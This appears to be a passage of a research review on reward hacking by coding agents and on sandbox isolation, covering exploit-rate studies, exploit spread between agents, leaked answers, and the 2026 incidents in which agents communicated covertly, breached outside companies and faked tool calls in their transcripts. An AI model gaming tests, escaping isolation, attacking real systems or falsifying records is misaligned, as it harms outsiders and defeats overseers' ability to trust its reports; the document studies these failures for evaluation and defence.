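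Every model exploited at least three tasks, with 105 exploited runs in total. (The two percentages would imply about 113 if all 17 models had completed all 38 tasks, so some runs are probably missing.) In the `certify_model` task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself. Since these models came from different developers, this suggests that the task was more responsible than any one model's disposition. Huang and colleagues likewise found that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model.

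In the 51 runs where they could date the start of the exploit, the median start was 71% of the way through. In the Terminal-Bench study, half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of the run. An agent that looks around its workspace at the start will soon find a planted folder, whereas a weak evaluation may not matter to it until it gets a disappointing result.

Researchers can also count exploits on benchmarks that were not designed to study conduct. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for unearned passes on several of them. On SWE-bench Pro, it counted 29 in 104 for GPT-5.1 Codex, 4 in 96 for GPT-6 Astra and none in 49 for Claude Opus 4.7, though the Claude result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Internet access also gives agents a natural opportunity to cheat. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild existing programs,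 AI judges flagged 20–36% of the work of three models with unrestricted access, even though the prompt prohibited cheating.

### A way to report a broken task

Exploits in ImpossibleBench were less frequent when models had permission to stop, at least for OpenAI's models. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether giving models a way to report the problem would have a similar effect. The study used nine EvilGenie problems with real defects, such as a scorer that rejects some correct solutions or test data that contain errors. Unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench, these can be solved honestly, but the scorer may not accept the solution.

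In some conditions, the agent had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority. In some, it had a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers. Eight models attempted each problem five times per condition, which makes 360 runs in each:

| Condition | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One-line instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
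| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Combining the policy and the tool worked best for every model, and six of the eight had no exploits under both. The 19 remaining exploits all came from two Gemini models. The rate of correct solutions stayed about the same (50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both), so the drop in exploits was not just agents giving up. The tool reduced exploits less than the policy did, and its effect was not due only to having a tool, because agents also read in the prompt that introduced it that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests".

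The 23.6% baseline overstates how often models in general exploit such problems, because Gomez first screened 14 models and left out six whose rates were too low. The label also covers any edit to a test file, even if the submitted solution was correct.

Many agents noticed a defect but did not report it. An AI judge found concerns about the tests in the visible reasoning or code comments of 797 out of 1,800 runs, but in only 213 final answers. Of the 154 reports agents filed with the reporting tool, 153 named the actual defect.

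Only two of the runs in which an agent reported a defect also contained an exploit. Gomez concludes that the tool redirected agents from exploiting defects to reporting them. But the agents that reported a defect may have been the ones that would have behaved well anyway. The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the models and problems were the same. Adding the tool to the policy cut the number of exploitative runs from 35 to 19.

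### When the prompt permits exploits

None of these studies asked the agent to cheat. If a prompt permits or requests exploits, an agent that finds one is doing what the user wants. The result shows that the scorer has a weakness and that the agent can exploit it, which is evidence of ability, not propensity. Bercovich's trial runs, in which the prompt asks the agent to hack the tests, are useful for this reason. Huang and colleagues also ran a condition that permitted exploits, which they call a "defensive stress test, not an estimate of deployment prevalence".

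Runs in which an agent is permitted to exploit a task can still help to interpret how often it does so spontaneously. Suppose two agents each exploit a task in 2% of ordinary runs, but when asked to exploit it, the first succeeds in 90% of runs and the second in 3%. The agents look equally well behaved in ordinary runs, but the first is usually holding back and the second mostly can't do it.

Thaman says that ImpossibleBench measures the capability to fabricate a solution, while the Reward Hacking Benchmark measures propensity. This seems wrong, because ImpossibleBench's prompts don't tell models to use exploits, and the strictest one forbids them. ImpossibleBench measures propensity when honest work can't earn a pass. Ability also affects the rate, since only successful exploits count.

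### Are planted temptations too artificial?

One objection to these designs is that they don't resemble ordinary software work. Developers seldom leave a folder of answers beside a task or write two tests that require opposite results. These oddities may also make an agent suspect it is being evaluated, and its behaviour may then be a poor guide to how it acts in real work.

Real projects also have broken tests and exposed answers. OpenAI's audits, described earlier, found many SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject correct work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for such tests automatically. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 public submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks it flagged as too strict and 88% of the others. Some of this difference may be because the flagged tasks are harder. However, of the solutions that had failed only the evaluation tests, 61% passed when the tests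 were loosened. Gomez's nine problems also had defects that nobody planted, and agents exploited them. Gomez also points to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some of the tasks in that incident were impossible as configured, and agents looked for ways around them instead of reporting them.

This shows that such occasions exist but not how common they are. The rate of exploits in real work depends on both:

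P(exploit in real work) = P(occasion arises) × P(exploit, given the occasion)

Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts tempt an agent to cheat in nearly every run, so that researchers can measure how often it cheats when tempted. They don't measure how often such temptations arise in ordinary tasks, and the number of broken tests in a benchmark is not a good estimate of that either. SWE-bench normally hides its evaluation tests from the agent, so an agent whose correct work fails an unfair test may never see a conflict that could tempt it to cheat.

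## Several agents competing or sharing work

In most of the testbeds described so far, an agent works alone and its score depends only on its own files. A second agent can be an adaptive opponent, a source of information, or a way for an exploit to spread.

When agents A and B compete, A's score in round i depends on both workspaces:

v_A(i) = S( W_A(i), W_B(i) )

A's score can therefore fall in a round even if its program improved, because B's improved more. To find out whether A's program improved, researchers would have to run its saved versions against a fixed set of opponents.

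### How a CodeClash tournament works

In CodeClash, two agents each write a program that plays a game against the other's program. There are six games, which the paper calls arenas. They include poker, tank duels and Core War, in which two small programs fight for control of a computer's memory. Both agents start from the same simple program, with the game's documentation and a copy of the game for testing. Each round has three steps:

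1. In the edit phase, each agent changes its own codebase without seeing the opponent's.
2. In the competition phase, the harness copies both codebases into a separate container and usually runs 1,000 games between them. The program that wins the most games, or in some arenas scores highest, wins the round. A program that doesn't run forfeits.
3. The harness copies the results and game logs into both codebases.

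The agent remembers nothing from earlier rounds except what is in the codebase, so it has to write down anything it wants to keep.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models, which form 28 pairs. Each pair played 10 tournaments of 15 rounds in every arena:

28 pairs × 6 arenas × 10 tournaments × 15 rounds = 25,200 rounds

The models were ranked by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343, and Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. With a 29-point lead, Sonnet 4.5 would be expected to beat GPT-5 in about 54% of tournaments. The order depends on the game. Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead in Core War but fourth in poker.

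### Recovering from a lost round

Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. For o3, the win rate was 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reconsider a failed strategy.

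The figures don't establish this, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be in a matchup that suits it badly. A hypothetical agent might win 95% of rounds in 70% of its matchups and 15% of rounds in the rest, whatever happened in the round before. It would win 71% of rounds overall, 25% after one loss and 15% after five, which is close to the results for Sonnet 4.5. Comparing recovery rates within the same pair and arena would remove much of this effect.

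The agents' logs give better evidence of poor adaptation. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether anything an agent had read or tested supported its edits. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, the edits had no such support in more than 65% of rounds, and for o3 the figure was almost 80%. In more than 17% of rounds, Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost, and it did so in 46% of rounds in the snake game. Some agents read only the opening lines of a game log, which didn't show how the game ended. Even so, o3 came third overall, so a model could do well against these opponents without learning much from its defeats.

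### When agents can read each other's code

In a separate test, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a read-only copy of the opponent's code from the previous round.

| Model | Rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the usual setting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 |

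The paper identifies the arena as Core War in one place and as Halite, a game of territory and resources, in another. Halite seems more likely because, in the main results, GPT-5 outranks Sonnet 4.5 in Halite but trails it badly in Core War.

GPT-5 gained the most but looked at the code the least, so access to the code doesn't obviously explain its gain. With only 30 tournaments in the test, the changes may be partly due to chance. Both agents also had access at once, so the benefit to one could cancel out the benefit to the other. Giving only one agent access would show whether reading the code helps.

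### What "strategy" means here

A strategy in CodeClash is a way of adapting a program to an opponent within the rules. A poker program may mislead its opponent by bluffing, but bluffing is a normal part of poker and is not evidence that the agent that wrote the program would deceive a user or a researcher.

Whether an act counts as an exploit depends on what the researchers allow. In the text games described earlier, Roth and colleagues counted reading a planted file of the opponent's instructions as an exploit, whereas Yang and colleagues supplied the opponent's code for the agents to use, so reading it was legitimate. Some agents in CodeClash also modified game logs, but these were their own copies, so the edits could not change the result in the way that tampering with the program that runs the games could.

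### Six programs in one game

Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models at a time. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% in two-player tournaments. The tournament winner took 28.6% of the points on average, compared with 78.0% with two players.

Some of this difference comes simply from having more players. If every round had a random winner, the winner would change 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. Relative to those baselines, the six-player games are still more volatile, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures. The tournament winner's share of the points is about 1.6 times an equal share with two players and 1.7 times with six, so winners were about equally dominant in both.

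Results are also harder to explain with more players. An agent that drops from first to fourth may have made a bad edit, or any of its five opponents may have made a good one. The final ranking was the same as in the two-player games, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places.

### Comparisons with human programmers

According to the abstract, top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". The paper's larger comparison, CC:Ladder, is hard to reconcile with this claim. The researchers collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble, a game of robot battles, and 264 for Core War, and ranked them by playing them against each other. A model starts with the code of the weakest human program and moves up the ranking as long as it keeps winning. It plays seven rounds at each step and keeps its files throughout. Its score is the rank of the highest-ranked program it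 beat across five attempts.

| Model | RobotRumble Elo | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | Core War Elo | Core War ladder (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

The appendix numbers the ranks upwards from the weakest program. If that numbering applies, GPT-5 mini beat the second-strongest human program in RobotRumble and the fifth-strongest in Core War. The ladder results would then nearly reverse the order of the four models in the main results, although Yang and colleagues call the two sets of results broadly consistent.

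If lower rank numbers mean stronger programs, the two orders mostly agree. Sonnet 4.5 would then have beaten only the 16 weakest of the 58 RobotRumble programs, which also fits the abstract better. But the appendix explicitly states the opposite, and the paper treats higher numbers as better when it compares harnesses. Until someone resolves this, the ladder is poor evidence either that models can match expert programmers or that they fall far short.

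Even a correct ranking would be weak evidence about a live contest, because the human programs never change while the model can keep revising its own. The models are also old, and a copy of Yang and colleagues' public leaderboard lists the same eight from 2025.

In a later study, *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) trained a small open-weight model on up to 430 of Sonnet 4.5's records from the snake game. Before the training, Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the reasoning in these records so that each step stated what the agent had observed, intended and done. The trained model beat Qwen3 Coder Plus by 12 rounds to 0, after Zhang excluded three rounds as abnormal, mostly because of failures by Qwen3 Coder Plus. It then lost to Claude 4.5 by 15 to 0. The study shows that training can lift a weak agent above the bottom of the 2025 table, but it also does not test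 newer frontier models or establish how current agents compare with people.

### How an exploit passes from one agent to another

Cooperating agents often reuse each other's code, which may contain an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other agents adopt the exploit.

They first created two "source" agents from small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained each model on about 47,000 invented documents describing ways to fool a test program, then rewarded it for passing tests that those methods could fool. The Qwen source learned mainly to change how the test program reports failures, while the Gemma source learned mainly to stop the program before it could record a failure.

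The "target" agents had no such training. In the simplest experiment, a target had to solve 163 hard programming problems as a member of a software team. Its reference material was 3, 5 or 10 solutions that the source had written for other problems, all labelled as having passed the automated grader. Hu and colleagues counted a target's program as an exploit if it contained a known method of fooling the tests, passed the vulnerable scorer and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these by hand and found no false positives. The count leaves out other kinds of exploit, such as memorised answers.

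They also tested letting a target revise its program after failed tests, consult a shared record of both agents' past work, or follow a written plan from the source. The results below are percentages with the Qwen source. The first two columns are for 10 reference solutions, and the last is for plans that the source could revise after each attempt.

| Target | Reference solutions | Feedback after failure | Shared record | Written plan |
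|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

The controls support the claim that the exploits came from the sources. When a source had only the documents or only the reward training, no target's rate exceeded 2.1% in the reference-solution test. With plans from an ordinary Qwen model, no rate exceeded 1.0%. But the spread depended on the exploit being in the files, not on special training. An ordinary Gemma model that the researchers told to use the exploit and encourage others to adopt it spread it roughly as well as the trained one.

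The columns are not directly comparable because the feedback column covers only problems that the target failed at first, and counts an exploit in any of up to eight further rounds. GPT-5.5 so had several chances to adopt the exploit on the problems that were hardest for it. Opus 4.7's rate is lower in that column partly because the runs in which it copied the exploit immediately usually passed and never reached the feedback stage.

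Copying an exploit is also weaker evidence of misconduct than inventing one. As Hu and colleagues point out, the Qwen source's exploit sat in a separate file that looked like part of the ordinary test setup, and a target may have copied it as a team convention. The Gemma source's exploit was more conspicuous and spread less. With 10 reference solutions, Opus 4.7 adopted the Gemma exploit in 18.6% of its programs and the Qwen exploit in 84.9%. These rates don't distinguish agents that understood the exploit from those that didn't.

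### When an exploit spreads and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also built chains of six target agents, where each agent saw the previous one's passing solutions. Only the first agent received anything from the original source. Across all the problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. On problems that the target could solve honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains and became more common in some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains.

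A small calculation explains why difficulty matters. Let x be the share of exploits among the passing solutions, and suppose that each new agent sees k of them at random. When x is small, the agent sees one exploit with a probability of about kx. If it then copies the exploit with probability θ, it produces exploits at a rate of kxθ. Let u be its rate of passing without an exploit when it has seen none. The share in the next generation is then roughly:

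x(next) ≈ R × x, where R = kθ / u

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, like an infection. Suppose an agent sees five solutions and copies an exploit 10% of the time. R is about 0.6 if the agent can solve 80% of the problems honestly, and 2 if it can solve only 25%. The copying rate is the same in both cases, but on the harder problems fewer honest solutions compete with the exploit.

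Hu and colleagues estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the copied code contained comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it didn't. Such comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the Gemini chains. The researchers then mixed genuine solutions into the pool, predicting that the exploit would start to die out when these made up about 53% of the candidates. It persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%. The test was small, with only three chains at each level, but it varied the share of genuine solutions directly.

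Code review lowers R if the reviewer rejects exploits more often than other solutions. A reviewer that accepted 20% of exploits and 90% of other passing solutions would reduce an R of 3.4 to about 0.8. In the planning experiment, every AI reviewer reduced the number of exploits accepted, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more exploits when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

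An exploit can also affect a team even if no other agent copies it. When another agent assigned work based on past results, it often favoured the exploiting agent over an ordinary version of the same model, presumably because the exploiting agent's pass record looked better.

### Why shared runs are not separate observations

Suppose that 100 agents work in ten groups of ten, and the members of each group share a library of code. Each group has a 10% chance that one agent posts an exploit, which the other nine then copy. The expected exploit rate is 10%, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the experiment contains no exploits. If the 100 agents worked separately, each with a 10% chance of using an exploit, the chance of no exploits would be about 0.003%. Ten exploits in the shared experiment could be one discovery and nine copies, so the experiment has ten independent observations rather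 than 100.

In CodeClash, one agent's win is the other's loss, and both carry their code into the next round, so these results are not independent. The 1,680 tournaments are a better count of the evidence than the 25,200 rounds because each tournament starts from fresh files. The same reasoning applies to the chains, where thousands of programs can descend from a few starting points.

Researchers can measure the effect of sharing by giving the library to some groups and not others, then comparing whole groups. The comparison is valid only if the groups stay separate, and they don't if agents find an unplanned way to exchange messages between runs.

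## Isolating the agent from answers, other runs and the internet

The sandbox has to keep runs separate from each other and keep the agent away from the host machine, the reference answers, and real systems outside the testbed. Each of these separations makes the workspace less like a developer's computer.

| Separation | Usual means | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from host | Container or virtual machine | The agent can't manage the machine itself, as a system administrator would |
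| Agent from reference answers | Answers stored elsewhere, project history removed, web blocked | The agent can't read old changes, documentation or pages linked from a bug report |
| One run from another | Fresh image (stored copy of the system), storage and passwords for each run | The agent has no colleagues or shared services |
| Testbed from real systems | Network filter that blocks every address not on a list | The agent works with stand-ins for websites and online services |

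A container shares the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel fault can expose the host. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, which adds a barrier but uses more memory and takes longer to start. OpenAI began requiring lightweight virtual machines for this kind of research after the July 2026 incident described below.

A network filter can change during a run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-bench Pro and kept 642 of its 731 public tasks. Their harness opens the network while it prepares the container, then limits the agent to the model's address, and reopens the network for scoring because 32 tasks need downloads. They also turned off web tools that some harnesses run outside the sandbox, because a filter on the container would not block them.

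Closing the network can give agents a new reason to cheat. When agents couldn't download a software library they needed, a few built a fake one outside the files they submitted. These runs passed in the agent's own container but failed when Dan and colleagues graded the submitted changes in a clean container.

### Answers in the project's history and on the web

Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fixes are public. A fix may also be included in the agent's copy of the project. Git, the program most projects use to track changes, stores earlier and later versions in a hidden folder. If researchers copy that folder and restore only the visible files to their state before the fix, the folder still contains the fix.

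*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a vulnerability in a library for cleaning up web pages. Before editing any code, the agent searched the version history for the original bug report's number and opened the change that had fixed the bug. A web search would have led to the same answer, so both routes need to be closed. The history can be deleted and replaced with a new one that contains only the faulty version. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) also found agents copying the developers' fixes from the history in SWE-bench Verified.

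Developers have good reasons to read a project's history, such as finding out why a piece of code looks odd, and bug reports often link to images and discussions. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts the loss of the linked pages to prevent leaks. Where it could not disable the commands for reading history, it counted a successful run as a failure if the agent had used them. This rule also fails an agent that read the history for an ordinary reason and found nothing useful. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) blocked the internet for SWE-bench Pro but left it on for Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks require it.

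### How much the leaks change scores

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports how often an agent retrieved known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, as measured by Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant. An AI auditor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

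Jain then removed the history and blocked every address except a list of sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. However, Cursor's model lost the most points. Figures from Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI also support the result. They report that an unnamed frontier model copied fixes word for word from GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those tasks remained solved. The loss of 114 tasks is 15.6% of the 731, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost in Cursor's test.

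A simple formula connects the amount of copying to the inflated score. Let c be the share of all tasks that the agent passes by copying, and r the share of those that it could have solved without the answer:

inflation = c × (1 − r)

In the GitHub case, c is 48% and r is 68%. In Cursor's case, c is about 55% (63% of 87.1%), and a drop of 14.1 points implies that r is about 74%. So both models could apparently have solved most of the tasks on which they copied. The number of copied answers is therefore a poor measure of how inflated a score is.

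These estimates are rough. Some of the 114 lost tasks might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub open, because agents don't solve the same tasks every time. In Cursor's test, the agent also lost access to legitimate help, such as documentation. The small drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that losing this help mattered little, unless that model rarely used the web anyway.

Leaks can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 Max by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points without it.

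The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Jain notes that agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, and that Cursor's copies of the projects dated from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history. Dan and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 5 looked for answers far less often. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. The two studies used different prompts and harnesses, so the difference may not come from the model.

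A sandbox can't remove what a model remembers from training, so only new or private tasks avoid this problem. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts gave models only the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and progressively more of the bug report, without the project's files. For every model, they found clear signs of leaked knowledge in more than 65% of the tasks, and the model could recall the fix or the tests in more than 18%. Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a limitation of their benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks with the network closed.

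### Agents that explore beyond their workspace

Agents can cross a boundary even when they have no score to raise. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents control of a body on a small simulated island for 30 hours without a task. In early runs without a sandbox, agents read the island's source code, or found parallel runs and began interacting with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Cloos and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened.

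They then put each agent in a sandbox with its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. Two of the study's main claims depend on that change. Cloos and colleagues treat 13 runs as independent histories, which would be wrong if the agents had interacted. They also credit agents with discovering techniques through play, such as throwing a block in mid-jump to make it fly higher. That claim would be in doubt if the agents could have looked up the physics in the source code.

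### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several forms of isolation failed at once in a test at OpenAI. The company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

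Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. The agents soon found a general way to produce the required answer without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

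OpenAI's technical report has a different emphasis and describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation better fits the fact that agents kept going after they could already produce the answers, but it is less certain than the counts of agents and messages because METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

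OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models communicated through unauthorised channels, compromised shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. These failures covered three of the four separations in the table. Each run had its own container, but many containers obtained their software from the same internal service. OpenAI had provided this service as a compromise between security and usefulness, since agents often need to install packages. The agents used it to reach both each other and the internet.

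A fresh container for each run also doesn't remove what earlier agents left in a shared service. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity in such a service and used it to regain privileged access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. The company's own chronology supports this. Agents in training began leaving each other notes in May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On July 5, staff shut down the shared service after finding that agents had taken control of it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 with some new restrictions, and the agents were communicating again the next day.

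### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

These agents did not have to break out of anything. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

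- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

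Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is a reasonable description of the open connection, and the false prompt helps explain why the models believed for so long that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's view is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real system, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

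The prompt could not replace a working network filter, and in this case it probably made the open connection more dangerous. A harness can test the filter by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's container before each run. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents.

The set-up was also unusually risky because the task was to attack something. Cursor's results suggest that an agent with a programming task and an unplanned internet connection is more likely to look up the answer than to break into a company.

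### Harm to outsiders and unusable results

The people affected by these breaches had not agreed to take part in an experiment. At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 parts of the company's production system, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and the package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

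A breach also makes the affected measurements unusable. An ExploitGym agent that passed might have had help from hundreds of others, and one that failed might have given up its own task on purpose. METR found that agents volunteered for experiments to gather information for the group, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own runs, and some of those runs crashed. Scores can therefore be too high or too low, so researchers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

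Contact between agents also distorts measurements of conduct. Most agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined the attack soon after it began, when they were seeing many requests and instructions from other agents. The proportion that joined describes how a connected group behaved on one occasion, so it is a poor estimate of how often one of these agents would attack an outside company if it worked alone.

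Researchers can close a simple leak and rerun the test, as Cursor did. OpenAI can't easily do this because it has shut down the research model that drove most of the attack. Leaks during training are even harder to undo. OpenAI found that one agent had copied a hidden reference program into its submission during training and received a reward for it. Such a reward makes a model more likely to do the same again, and a better sandbox for later tests would not remove that tendency.

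### Records outside the agent's reach

After a breach, investigators need records the agent could not have edited. If the harness and the network filter store a log of every tool call and connection outside the sandbox, investigators can work out what the agent did, what information reached it and when. They can then discard the affected runs and keep the others, provided the logs are complete enough to show that the breach did not affect them.

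METR had a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. By matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, METR could follow how a plan spread and why agents joined it. To check for gaps, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because containers had reset during the runs and erased recent entries.

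Agents had wanted to fool the scorer by changing what their transcripts showed, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that they had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find. Agents could also have altered the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out. A second log, kept by a separate system, would let investigators look for mismatches.

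Outsiders' records can also fill gaps. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which it had made public four days earlier.

Smaller testbeds can follow the example of Cloos and colleagues, whose software saves the complete state of the island at regular intervals and records every change in between, so they can replay a run from any moment. A software testbed that already saves workspaces and tool calls can add a log of network requests. If an agent's score jumped in round 6, researchers could then check whether it had downloaded the developers' fix just before.

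Someone also has to read the records. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest had happened in April.

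## Deciding which runs count as exploits

A researcher with complete records of a run still has to decide whether it contains an exploit. That decision depends on the evidence and the definition of an exploit, and changing either can change a model's exploit rate severalfold.

### Five kinds of evidence

In the table, a false positive is an honest run that the method flags, and a false negative is an exploit that it misses.

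| Evidence | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | An honest program that overlooks a rare case | An exploit in a run that also fails the visible tests |
| Changes to protected files | An agent that deletes the tests while tidying up | Memorised answers in the agent's own file |
| Access logs | An agent that opens an answer file but makes no use of it | A route that nobody thought to log |
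| A model that reads code or transcripts | Honest code that looks odd | An exploit with a plausible excuse, or one outside the material the model sees |
| Human review | A clumsy attempt that looks like a trick | A run that no other method passed on for review |

The logs of planted files described earlier show that an agent opened a file, but showing that the file affected the result can take more evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on a task to match telecom records. One agent wrote a matching program using the data it was given. The other found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. A network log would show the download, but someone would still have to recognise the files as answers rather than ordinary reference material.

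They also describe an agent that tried to edit a stored build during a theorem-proving task and gave up. The edit never reached the submission, so it did not affect the grade. (The same agent did cheat in another way, by switching off part of the proof checker.)

### The EvilGenie workspace

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared several of these methods on the same runs. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and gave the agent a folder with four files:

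- `problem.md` contains the problem and the instructions.
- `solution.py` is a template for the agent's program.
- `test_cases.json` contains the visible test cases.
- `test.py` runs the program on those cases and reports failures.

The agent has ten minutes and can read, edit and run all four files. The researchers withhold a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and do not tell the agent about them.

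Gabor and colleagues sort improper solutions into three classes. A *hardcoded* solution contains the answers to particular test cases or reads them from the test file. In a *modified testing procedure*, the agent changes the tests or the program that runs them. A *heuristic* solution works on many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by calculating small cases correctly and always answering 0 for large ones. They count the first two as reward hacking. They classify heuristics, and deleting the test files after a pass, as "misaligned" but not as reward hacking.

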